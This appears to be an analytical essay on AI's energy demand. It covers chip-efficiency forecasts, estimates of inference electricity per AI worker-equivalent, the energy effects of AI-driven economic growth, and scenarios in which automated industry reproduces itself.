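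The doubling fixes total electricity use, but we can't tell from it whether the original error was in the energy per operation or in the number of operations. If energy per operation is too high, the model must have too little computation. In the baseline, all US AI computing in 2030 is about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will be capable of 1.1 × 10²¹ operations a second in 2026. At full speed for a year, that single site would perform 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations.

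This problem has fairly little effect on the electricity projections, because demand in the model grows in proportion from a starting level that matches the statistics. But it makes the numbers of operations too unreliable to compare with the size of real training runs.

### How long efficiency gains must last

The scenarios still show that the date when efficiency stops improving can matter as much as the yearly rate of improvement. Kim and colleagues find that this date can shift the point at which demand starts to outweigh efficiency gains by decades. Their Rapid case has a 35-fold efficiency gain by 2035, but the Slow case, in which efficiency never stops improving, catches up in about 2057.

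The effect is larger when computation grows at a more realistic pace. Suppose it grows 20% a year from 2025, which would be slow by recent standards. By 2050 there would be 95 times as much of it:

| Efficiency path from 2025 | Efficiency gain by 2050 | Electricity use in 2050 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid rate until 2030, then level | 4.4-fold | 22 times |
| Rapid rate until 2035, then level | 19-fold | 4.9 times |
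| Rapid rate until 2040, then level | 85-fold | 1.1 times |
| Slow rate throughout | 13-fold | 7.3 times |

Each extra five years at the Rapid rate cuts electricity use in 2050 by a factor of 4.4, so a forecaster needs good reasons for the stopping date. Kim and colleagues based their date on Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 analysis of 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. It assumes that transistors can't shrink much below the width of a few atoms and predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035.

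That analysis only weakly supports a halt in energy efficiency gains. It forecasts a chip's top speed, which designers can also raise by using more power, and it leaves out tensor cores and chips stacked in layers. Epoch AI later estimated that energy efficiency itself could improve 200-fold, which would take until about 2041 at the Rapid rate. Six more years of progress after 2035 would cut electricity use in 2050 nearly sixfold, which in the 20% example would put it slightly below its 2025 level. The Slow case would reach the same limit in about 2074, but Kim and colleagues let its efficiency gains continue to the end of the century.

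## Starting from the work AI would do

In Kim and colleagues' model, no other industry uses what the AI industry produces. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts instead from the work AI would do. Its author, who has a background in engineering and energy, picks an amount of human work that AI might replace or add and calculates the electricity needed for inference. The work of a billion people comes to about 5,000 TWh a year, over a sixth of the electricity the world consumed in 2025.

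### From a workday to kilowatt-hours

The unit of work is what a person does in eight hours. The author estimates how many tokens an AI would need for it, what they would cost, and how much of that money would pay for electricity:

| Step | Central value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per workday | 12 million | 12 million tokens |
| Price per million tokens | $1.40 | $16.80 of revenue |
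| Share of revenue spent on delivery | 60% | $10.08 |
| Electricity's share of delivery cost | 12% | $1.21 |
| Electricity price | $0.06 per kWh | 20 kWh |

Delivery covers the chips, buildings, networks and power needed to run the models, but not research or marketing. At 250 workdays a year, one worker-equivalent uses about 5,000 kWh annually, so a billion would use about 5,000 TWh.

If AI did 10% as much work as today's human workforce, it would need about 2,000 TWh a year. At 100% it would need about 20,000 TWh, and at 500% about 100,000 TWh, which is more than half of the world's current primary energy use.

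The inputs are ranges, such as token prices from $0.05 to $9 per million tokens, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines them. The median calculated from the post's formulas is about 9 kWh per workday, less than half the average, because a few very high values pull the average up.

The average of 12 million tokens depends almost entirely on the upper limit. The author's chosen distribution has an average equal to the lowest value, plus four times the most likely value, plus the highest value, all divided by six. The lowest value is 500,000 tokens and the highest is 70 million. The most likely value is entered as 200,000, which is below the minimum and presumably a mistake. The average is therefore roughly a sixth of 70 million. Raising the limit to 100 million, the figure the author mentions in the text, would raise the average to about 17 million.

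### How many tokens a workday takes

The first version of the post assumed about 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, or $700 a day, which is more than many professionals earn. With the other inputs unchanged, that many tokens would take 840 kWh per workday, and a billion worker-equivalents would need more than the world's primary energy supply.

A reader, Mo Putera, then pointed the author to data from real use. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) describe how their research firm, SemiAnalysis, uses AI agents to build financial models and draw charts. Putera roughly estimated that the tokens for eight hours of an analyst's work cost $7 to $30. At the firm's price of about $0.99 per million tokens, that is about 7 to 30 million tokens.

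That price is far below the list price because agents reread so much. At each step, an agent rereads the conversation and files so far. The provider keeps a processed copy of them, called a cache, and reusing it costs a tenth as much as new input.

The author suggested a central estimate of 5 million tokens. Putera thought that was too low and proposed 15 million. The current figure is 12 million. One comment thus led to a roughly 40-fold cut in the electricity estimate. The new figure is better because it is based on real work, but it still depends on one reader's interpretation of one firm's examples. The author calls the model an initial exploration and says token use is its least certain part.

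Newer data fit the revised range. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) covers ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The engineer used 0.99 billion tokens on 752 task requests, about 1.3 million per request and 20 million per working day. But the engineer was working too, so the data don't show how many hours of human work the tokens replaced.

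Some companies use far more. Nishball and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens a month per employee, or roughly 240 million per working day. Either each employee directs the equivalent of 20 extra workers, or a day's work often takes many more tokens than Putera's examples suggest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that 85,000 Meta employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 34 million each per working day.

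Harder work could also take more tokens. The author notes that in METR's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to need a budget of tens of millions of tokens for tasks that take people a few hours. Failed attempts also use tokens, so if people accept only half of an AI's results, each accepted result takes twice as many.

The number of tokens needed for the same work varies by model. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* cites user tests in which Anthropic's newer model used 37% more tokens per request. Better models can also need fewer tokens. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* observes that Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus but solves the same problem with fewer tokens, which offsets much of the price difference.

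### What token prices reveal about electricity

The assumption that delivery takes 60% of revenue is based mainly on gross margins of around 40% at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026. At that margin, delivery would take less than 30% of revenue, which would halve the electricity estimate.

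The model also uses two different electricity prices, which roughly doubles its result. Its 12% share for electricity is based on a 1 GW data centre that costs $35 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power. Spreading the construction cost over three to five years puts electricity at 10% to 16% of the total. But 1 GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so a $1.3 billion bill implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The model then converts dollars into electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity would be only 4% to 7% of the data centre's costs.

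Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) uses the same method, assuming that electricity makes up 25% of costs and is priced at 10 cents per kWh, and gets 20 TWh from $8 billion of spending. That is 2.5 kWh per dollar of cost, compared with 2 kWh in the Forum model and about 1 kWh for the 1 GW data centre when the share and price are consistent with each other. A share and a price that are each plausible can therefore be implausible together.

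With SemiAnalysis's token price, a 30% delivery share and a 6% electricity share, the calculation becomes

*12 × $0.99 × 0.30 × 0.06 ÷ $0.06 per kWh ≈ 3.6 kWh per workday*

Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to energy. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold. If a resulting shortage doubled token prices, the Forum model's electricity estimate would also double, even though the machines would use no more power.

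### Energy per token, calculated directly

An estimate based on energy per token doesn't depend on prices. Anthropic doesn't publish energy measurements, so Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy used for their engineer's tokens in two ways. A method that ignores input text gave about 10 kWh for the ten weeks. Their own method gave about 250 kWh because it includes the energy used to read the cache, the stored form of the whole conversation, which the model has to read from memory to produce each new token. In a typical request, the model wrote only 389 new tokens but had 153,000 cached tokens to read.

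Nobody has checked either method against metered energy for such long conversations. The larger figure works out to 0.25 kWh per million tokens, or 3 kWh for a workday of 12 million tokens, compared with 0.12 kWh for the same workday using the smaller figure.

Epoch AI's capacity estimates allow another check. Epoch calculated how fast 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, and adjusted the result to match real tests. For requests with 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it estimated that the chips could produce 500 million output tokens a second. At 1.4 kW per chip, multiplied by 2.5 to include the rest of the data centre, the total power draw would be about 12 GW. That is 24 joules per output token, or 0.18 joules per token counting input tokens as well. At that rate, a workday would take 0.6 kWh.

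The leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times as high, but Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin, while Kimi's price is close to cost. If energy use is proportional to the cost of running a model, GPT-5.5 would use about 3.75 times as much energy as Kimi K2.6, or 2.3 kWh per workday.

The blogger caseymilkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 chip replaces an hour of expert work, for tasks that models can already do. At that rate, replacing eight hours of expert work takes four hours on the 700-watt chip, which uses 7 kWh with the same allowance for the building. The estimate is based on older models and relies partly on prices.

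| Method | kWh per workday | A billion worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Forum model as published | 20 | 5,000 TWh |
| Forum model with revised money inputs | 3.6 | 900 TWh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, cache included | 3.0 | 760 TWh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, input ignored | 0.12 | 30 TWh |
| Epoch AI's capacity estimate, Kimi K2.6 | 0.6 | 150 TWh |
| Same, scaled to GPT-5.5 | 2.3 | 580 TWh |
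| caseymilkweed | 7 | 1,750 TWh |

The published average therefore looks several times too high for the work agents do today, and 3 kWh seems a better central figure. But most of the rows assume 12 million tokens, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption.

The IEA's central projection for 2030 has AI-focused data centres using 465 TWh. If a third of that went to inference, and each worker-equivalent used 3 kWh per working day, it would support about 200 million worker-equivalents, or 6% of the world's workforce. AI could therefore change office work a great deal without using more electricity than the IEA projects.

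Energy per token also varies with the kind of work. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, fitted a formula to measurements of 13 models on H100 chips. They cite median prompts of 68,000 tokens for agents, compared with about 900 for ordinary requests. An agent's request takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, or 4.8 times with caching. Since the agent's prompt is about 75 times as long, multiplying its total tokens by a chatbot's energy per token would greatly overestimate the energy it uses.

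Fewer tokens don't always mean less energy, either. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compares three coding systems, and the one that used the fewest tokens used the most energy, probably because it reused less cached text. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026), the 4-bit version of a model used less energy per token than the 8-bit version on a database task, but more per completed task. Energy per completed task would be a much better input than tokens per workday, if researchers measured it for enough kinds of work.

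### The 2030 example

The author also asks what it would take for AI to replace half of human labour by 2030, assuming 1,000 TWh of extra electricity a year for four years, or 4,000 TWh. At 15 million tokens per workday, AI would need about 11,000 TWh. The author calls this close to the target and concludes that average use must stay around 10 million tokens.

Electricity needs are proportional to tokens, so 10 million tokens would still require 7,300 TWh. Staying within 4,000 TWh would mean a stricter limit of about 5.5 million tokens, even if AI received all the new electricity. The IEA, however, expects data centres to take less than a tenth of demand growth to 2030.

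But the example also holds efficiency fixed for four years, which matters more. If chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year, they will be 3.8 times as efficient by 2030, which would reduce the 11,000 TWh to 2,900 TWh, within the limit. At 3 kWh per workday, AI doing the work of half the workforce would need about 1,300 TWh even if efficiency did not improve.

Recent gains have been faster than that. Nishball and colleagues report that the best GB300 system produces about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 system, using 8-bit numbers. Each GB300 chip has twice the rated power of an H100, so energy per token falls roughly eightfold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

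Assuming constant energy efficiency is much too pessimistic for a fixed set of tasks. It is more reasonable for whatever work AI will be doing in 2030, because users have so far used much of the efficiency gain for larger models and harder tasks. To replace half of all labour, AI would have to do work well beyond that of today's analysts and programmers, and tokens per workday could rise as fast as energy per token falls.

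### Worker-equivalents as a unit

The "digital worker" is a loosely defined unit, as Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI show in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted these into workers in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. The second used METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

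Combining the two, Denain and colleagues estimated 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the worldwide number in early 2026 at 6.8 million, fewer than Denain and colleagues' central estimate for one company months earlier. It assumes each digital employee writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week.

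Denain and colleagues' figures also imply an energy use per worker. They put OpenAI's inference capacity at the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips. At 1.75 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the data centre, these would use 20 GWh a day if they ran continuously, or 2.9 kWh for each of 7 million workers. This is very close to the other estimates, but the match is partly luck, because the full range for the number of workers gives anywhere from 0.07 to 50 kWh per worker.

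All these estimates apply only to tasks AI can already do. Much of the world's workforce farms, builds, drives or cares for people, and AI would need robots to do these jobs. The Forum model leaves out the energy to make and run those robots, so its 100% and 500% cases are best read as very large amounts of computer work.

Even for computer work, AI may not come in units comparable to individual workers. The author points out that small specialised programs could do many tasks with far less energy than a general agent. Cheap agents could also make it normal to try twenty approaches at once and keep the best, which would be too expensive with human workers.

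The model takes the amount of work as an input, but that amount would depend on the price. Suppose AI does for $17 a day the work a professional now does for $400. With a price elasticity of 1, people would buy about 24 times as much of that work, far beyond the 500% case for that profession. Electricity use could depend more on how much new work people would find worth buying than on how many existing jobs AI replaces.

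## How AI-driven economic growth would change total energy use

The IEA's highest case for data centres in 2035 comes to about 6 EJ, less than 1% of the energy the world uses today. Faster economic growth could add much more, because richer people and busier factories also need energy for heating, transport and manufacturing. Energy intensity, the energy an economy uses per unit of output, links growth to energy use:

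*growth in energy use = growth in output × change in energy intensity*

If economic output grows 3% and energy intensity (energy use per unit of output) falls 2%, energy use rises by about 1%, because 1.03 × 0.98 ≈ 1.01.

### How far rich and poor economies have separated output from energy

World output has grown 3.3% a year since 2000 and energy demand 1.9%, according to the IEA. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, has therefore fallen about 1.4% a year, or 29% over 25 years. The IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of around 30%. Economists call this relative decoupling, because energy use grew more slowly than output but still rose about 60% over the 25 years.

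Advanced economies have gone further, to absolute decoupling, in which energy use falls while output grows. Their energy use per person peaked in the mid-2000s and has since fallen 15%, while output per person rose by a quarter. In poorer economies, people spend more of their extra income on energy-intensive goods and services, and total demand keeps rising.

The fall in rich countries' energy use as their economies grew is a weak guide to what would happen in an AI-driven boom. These countries import many goods that took energy to make elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do. They also grew slowly. Their output rose by a quarter in about twenty years, or only 1.1% a year, so a fall of nearly 2% a year in energy use per unit of output was enough to cut their total use. The same fall would barely slow the rise in energy use if output were growing 30% a year.

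Worldwide, energy intensity fell 1.2% a year from 1990 to 2010, according to the *Energy Efficiency* section of Tracking SDG7, a report on progress towards the United Nations' energy goals. Power Technology puts the decline at about 2% a year from 2010 to 2019, and the IEA puts it at 1.3% a year since then. The international goal is 4% a year. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) estimated faster improvement in some fast-growing economies for 2025, with over 3% in China and over 4% in India, compared with 1.8% worldwide.

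### From faster tasks to higher GDP

The IEA's 2026 estimate of what AI-driven growth would do to energy demand starts from economic modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, describe the model. It has roughly four steps:

1. Take the productivity gains that experiments have found in particular tasks.
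2. Estimate what share of each industry's tasks AI could help with.
3. Estimate how many firms will use AI for their main work within ten years.
4. Put the resulting gains for each industry into a model of world trade, which works out how prices, wages and output change in each country.

Suppose AI raises productivity by 30% in the tasks it can help with. If it can help with half of a bank's tasks, and 40% of banks adopt it, productivity in banking rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 30%, or 6%, over the decade. If it can help with a tenth of a builder's tasks, and 20% of builders adopt it, productivity in construction rises by 0.6%. In the trade model, the banks' customers, including those abroad, then pay less for banking.

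The experimental evidence is more mixed than the IEA suggests. The IEA reports that AI typically cuts the time for tasks such as writing, translation and customer support by 15% to 50%. But in its table of studies, it lists METR's 2025 trial as finding that software developers worked 19% faster with AI, when the trial found that they took 19% longer.

In the OECD's central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did. It adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country. Countries with big finance, technology and professional service industries gain the most. The model assumes that the share of people in work stays the same, so it can't represent AI that replaces most workers.

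World GDP in 2035 is 1.3% to 3.8% above the baseline. The range seems to reflect how much of AI's contribution the baseline already includes, which the IEA says is hard to separate out. The boost is small across this range, since at the average growth rate since 2000, the world would reach the same output 5 to 14 months later without AI's boost.

### From higher GDP to energy demand

The IEA put the extra GDP into its energy models for each major economy. This raised energy demand in 2035 by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 EJ, which is roughly the annual energy use of the United Kingdom at the low end and Japan at the high end. The IEA's summary of the same report gives 1% to 4%, but those are the GDP figures rounded to whole numbers. The IEA may have confused the two, so the range in the full analysis is probably right.

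In advanced economies, energy demand falls in the baseline, and the largest AI boost just keeps it at its present level. In emerging and developing economies, demand rises by 13% in the baseline and 16% with the largest boost. Most of their extra output is in China and India, which have large service industries and also make goods for countries that AI has made richer.

The increase in energy use is small mainly because the OECD's increase in GDP is small. Even if energy demand rose in full proportion to GDP, it would be only 3.8% higher. Each extra 1% of GDP raises energy demand by about 0.7%, because most of the growth is in office work and rich countries, but this explains only a small part of why the increase is small.

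The estimate is exploratory, and the IEA leaves it out of the scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook*. In the IEA's models, energy policy and energy technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does. For example, demand would rise by less if people spent their extra income on electric cars and better air conditioners.

### What AI could save

The IEA estimates savings of over 13 EJ by 2035 from known uses of AI, equal to 3% of the world's final energy. The full report gives a total of around 14 EJ, including 8 EJ in industry. In energy-intensive industries such as steel and aluminium, these uses can cut energy costs by 3% to 10%, for instance by adjusting a process in response to sensor readings or detecting faulty products early.

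These savings depend on companies nearly everywhere adopting tools that a few now use. The IEA took its figures from case studies, and plants that volunteer for a trial may have more to gain than the average plant. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Many also have old equipment without digital controls, or data they can't share or combine. Rebound could also cancel part of the savings.

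The IEA warns against subtracting its estimate of 14 EJ of savings from its estimate of 6 to 19 EJ of growth to find AI's net effect on energy use, because the estimates differ in scope and reliability. The savings figure is what widespread adoption of AI could achieve, while the growth figure is the modelled result of a particular economic scenario. The savings are also measured in final energy, and the primary energy saved would be larger.

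In *AI and the Net-Zero Journey*, a review by Shell researchers, Devarakota, Tsesmetzis and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, expecting AI's benefits to outweigh the early strain on power supplies in the long run. However, they focus mainly on carbon dioxide emissions, which can fall through cleaner power even while energy use rises.

### Savings and rebound in three US sectors

*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) combines energy savings and rebound in one calculation for the United States. It covers energy use in commercial buildings, industry and commercial transport, but excludes data centres. Energy is measured in quads. One quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 1.06 EJ (293 TWh).

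They started from ratings of how many tasks in each of 923 occupations a language model could do or speed up. They assigned each occupation to a sector and used its share of employment to estimate how much of the sector's energy AI could affect. The change in that energy is

*net change = exposed energy × [(1 − η) × (1 + ε) − 1]*

where *η* is the energy saved per unit of activity and *ε* is the growth in activity that lower costs cause. With a 20% saving, energy use stays the same if activity grows by 25%, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. He and colleagues drew the inputs at random from ranges in earlier research and repeated the calculation 10,000 times.

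| Sector | Energy used (quads) | Exposed to AI | Net change at full adoption | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 6.8 | 4.2 | −0.22 | −0.50 to +0.08 |
| Industry | 18.9 | 4.5 | +1.25 | +0.49 to +2.19 |
| Commercial transport | 10.2 | 3.4 | +1.12 | +0.40 to +2.02 |
| Total | 35.9 | 12.1 | +2.16 | +0.52 to +4.12 |

At full adoption, the total increase is about 630 TWh (2.15 quads), which is 6% of the energy these sectors use and 3.6 times the electricity that US data centres used in 2023. If firms adopted AI only a quarter as fully, the increase would be 0.54 quads. The increase would also vary widely between states. At full adoption, Texas, with its heavy industry and freight, would use 0.43 quads more, and New York only 0.04 quads more.

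Commercial buildings use less energy because offices don't need much more heating or lighting when these get cheaper. Industry and transport use more because lower costs lead to more production and freight. Energy use fell in 88% of the runs for commercial buildings and rose in over 99% for both industry and transport.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model's assumptions largely determine whether energy use rises or falls in each sector. The model multiplies a basic rebound by a number for each sector, and energy use rises if that number is above roughly 0.8. He and colleagues assumed 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. They acknowledge that the direction of change depends on demand and that nobody has yet measured rebound from AI in these sectors.

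The assumed growth in activity is also large. The result implies that lower costs raise activity in the exposed part of industry by at least half. Some of the evidence for such strong responses comes from ride-hailing and self-driving cars, which may be a poor guide to steel mills or freight trains. He and colleagues cite a long-run rebound of about 32% for road transport in general, which, in the usual sense of rebound, would cancel only a third of the saving and leave energy use lower than before. When they converted the earlier research more strictly, the national increase halved to 1.1 quads.

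On the other hand, the study leaves out new products and services, which could add a lot to energy use over a few decades. It also relies on ratings of language models, so it gives little weight to robots. It is useful evidence that energy for computing may not be AI's largest effect on energy use, but the size and even the direction of the effect from economic growth remain uncertain.

### What 30% growth would mean

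Transformative AI could produce much faster growth than either analysis considers. The lowest estimate the IEA lists, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is about 1% more GDP in total over ten years. The highest is growth of 18% a year, in a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which developers achieve artificial general intelligence. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* suggests growth of 30% a year or more.

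At 30%, with intensity falling 2% a year as it did in the 2010s, energy use grows by a factor of

*1.30 × 0.98 = 1.274*

or about 27% a year. It doubles in 2.9 years. After ten years the world would use about 11 times as much energy as now, or 7,400 EJ a year. In the first year alone, demand would rise by about 180 EJ, so a single month's growth would cancel the entire 14 EJ that the IEA thinks AI could save.

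If the economy grew 30% a year, energy intensity (energy used per unit of output) would have to fall by 1 − (1.03 ÷ 1.30), or about 21% a year, to hold energy growth to 3%. At that pace, intensity would fall 30% in about 18 months, a reduction that took the world 25 years. After a decade, each unit of output would require about a tenth of the energy it does now.

The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. In the OECD and McKinsey rows, the growth rate is the average since 2000 plus each organization's estimate of AI's contribution. McKinsey's estimate also includes other kinds of automation.

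| Growth estimate | Output growth per year | Energy growth if intensity falls 2% a year | Energy use doubles in | Yearly fall in intensity needed for 3% energy growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average since 2000 | 3.3% | 1.2% | 57 years | 0.3% |
| OECD, largest boost | 3.7% | 1.6% | 43 years | 0.7% |
| McKinsey, top of range | 6.7% | 4.6% | 16 years | 3.5% |
| Korinek and Suh, general intelligence | 18% | 16% | 4.8 years | 13% |
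| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 27% | 2.9 years | 21% |

Energy intensity in India and China fell in 2025 by about the amount required in the McKinsey row. No fall in these records is anywhere near those required in the last two rows.

Energy intensity would probably fall faster than 2% a year during such a boom, though. With the stock of equipment growing 30% a year, more than half of all machines would be less than three years old, and new machines usually use less energy. As another rough check, the IEA's ratio of 0.7% more energy for each 1% of extra GDP gives slower energy growth of about 20% a year, which would double energy use in nearly four years, but this applies the ratio far beyond the range it came from.

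The calculation also assumes that power stations and fuel production can grow 27% a year. If they couldn't, energy would become expensive, firms would work harder to save it, and output would probably grow by less than 30%.

### Growth in services and growth in physical goods

Output can grow without much more energy if people mainly buy better software, medical advice, entertainment or design. National accounts count improvements in quality as growth, so a much better drug can add to GDP even if it takes no more energy to make than the old one.

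AI services themselves use little energy per dollar of value. On the earlier estimate, an AI agent uses about 3 kilowatt-hours (10.8 megajoules) to do a day of human-equivalent office work. If that work is worth the $400 a professional might charge, it takes 0.027 megajoules per dollar, about 1/200 of the world average. If competition lowers the price to the $12 that the tokens cost, it takes 0.9 megajoules per dollar, about a sixth of the average.

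The projected rise in energy use depends heavily on the price statisticians use to value AI services. After ten years of 30% annual growth, output would be 13.8 times as large. If all the growth were in AI services and nothing became more efficient, energy use would rise by 6% with the services valued at $400 a day, but would triple at $12 a day. Statisticians update their prices regularly, so they would measure most of the growth at prices closer to the lower one.

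Falling prices also make it hard for services alone to keep the economy growing at 30%. When a service becomes very cheap, its share of spending often shrinks and slower-growing industries make up more of the economy, which economists call the Baumol effect. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) allow for this effect in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, which estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. If people always wanted services and physical goods in the same proportions, the economy could grow 30% a year only if the output of houses, food and vehicles did too.

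O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who are critics of the pursuit of GDP growth in wealthy nations, argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the scale of economic activity under explosive growth would dwarf any efficiency gains. Their case is convincing for growth in physical goods but weaker for growth in services. Rich countries have also shown that energy use can fall while output grows, at least when growth is slow.

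O'Neill and colleagues also explain why growth forecasts differ so much. Low forecasts are based on the abilities of recent models and assume slow adoption and limits on demand, while high forecasts assume that AI improves itself and replaces human labour. The same assumptions largely determine energy use. If AI remains a tool for office workers, growth stays within a few percentage points of normal and adds little to energy demand. If AI can do all office work but no physical work, output could rise quickly for some years with fairly little extra energy, until shortages of builders, nurses and physical goods slowed growth.

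The outcome with the highest energy use requires AI that can also do physical work cheaply. Robots are still far from this. The IEA reports that humanoid robots for industry cost at least $100,000 and that some multi-purpose robots run for only an hour or two on a charge. To last a full shift, they would need batteries that store about twice as much energy for their weight, which would take around ten years to develop at the present rate of improvement. Companies installed about 550,000 industrial robots in 2024, and annual installations have hardly grown in recent years.

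Transformative AI might solve these problems much sooner. If robots could do most construction and manufacturing work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit physical output, and firms could use much of that output to build more factories, mines and power stations. Energy use would then probably grow almost as fast as the economy.

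## Energy use if automated industry can reproduce itself

An industrial explosion is a scenario in which robots build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, so that physical output grows ever faster. With today's solar technology and all output reinvested in growth, world power use could rise from about 18 TW to 1,000 TW (one petawatt, or PW) in around eight years. This is an upper limit, and actual power use could stay well below it.

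### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar set out the scenario in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. They call it a rough research note, and they expect the scenario to unfold in three stages.

At first, AI would direct human workers. It would watch their work through phones or sensors, advise each person and plan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would give roughly ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, the world would use about 200 TW before robots began building other robots. The tenfold figure is probably too high because it is based only on labour,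 and workers who produce more also need more materials.

Robots would then replace the human workers. Finally, nanotechnology (very small machines) would speed up production again, because small things generally reproduce faster than large ones.

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from two calculations that automated factories could double it in about a year with present physical technology. In the first, US manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and machines each year, so reproducing those assets would take about two years, or less if AI managed production better. In the second, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but doubling would take longer because the robots would also have to build new factories. Their appendix ends with a figure of "a few years",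 so one year is only a rough guide.

Growth would also speed up as manufacturers gained experience and robots became cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the number of robots initially doubled every year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

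These estimates say little about whether the power supply could keep up.

### How fast an economy can copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examines the physical side in much more detail in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The series uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machine parts. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings and how quickly they wear out.

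With a single industry, the calculation is simple:

*growth rate = (output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) ÷ equipment needed*

Suppose an industry owns $90 million of equipment and makes $100 million of machines a year. It uses $50 million of that output as parts and $5 million to replace worn-out machines, which leaves $45 million for expansion. The industry can therefore grow at 45 ÷ 90, or 0.5 a year. Binder's rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or 1.4 years in this example.

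Binder does the same for 398 industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 4.7% today.

Binder then adds two industries to replace human labour, one making robots and one running data centres. A humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight GPUs, including its share of the building, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. It draws 12 kilowatts, or 3.2 kWh per human workday, close to the 3 kWh estimated earlier for today's AI agents. This agreement is partly luck, because Binder's figure depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

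The table shows how further allowances slow growth, assuming factories run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. Each row includes all the allowances above it.

| Allowance | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Delays in building and installation | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
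| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The costs of robots and computing have little effect on the rate. If both were ten times as high, the rate in the second row would still be 0.46. This matters because the model assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000, while Binder puts the present cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Binder assumes that mining will need twice as much equipment per unit of output as it does today. Metals are a fairly minor constraint, since iron ore is abundant and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is scarcer, and building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

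Delays lose more output in a fast-growing economy because the steel in a half-built factory could have been used to make more steel elsewhere. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. In the last row, a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later and reinvests a little over half of output.

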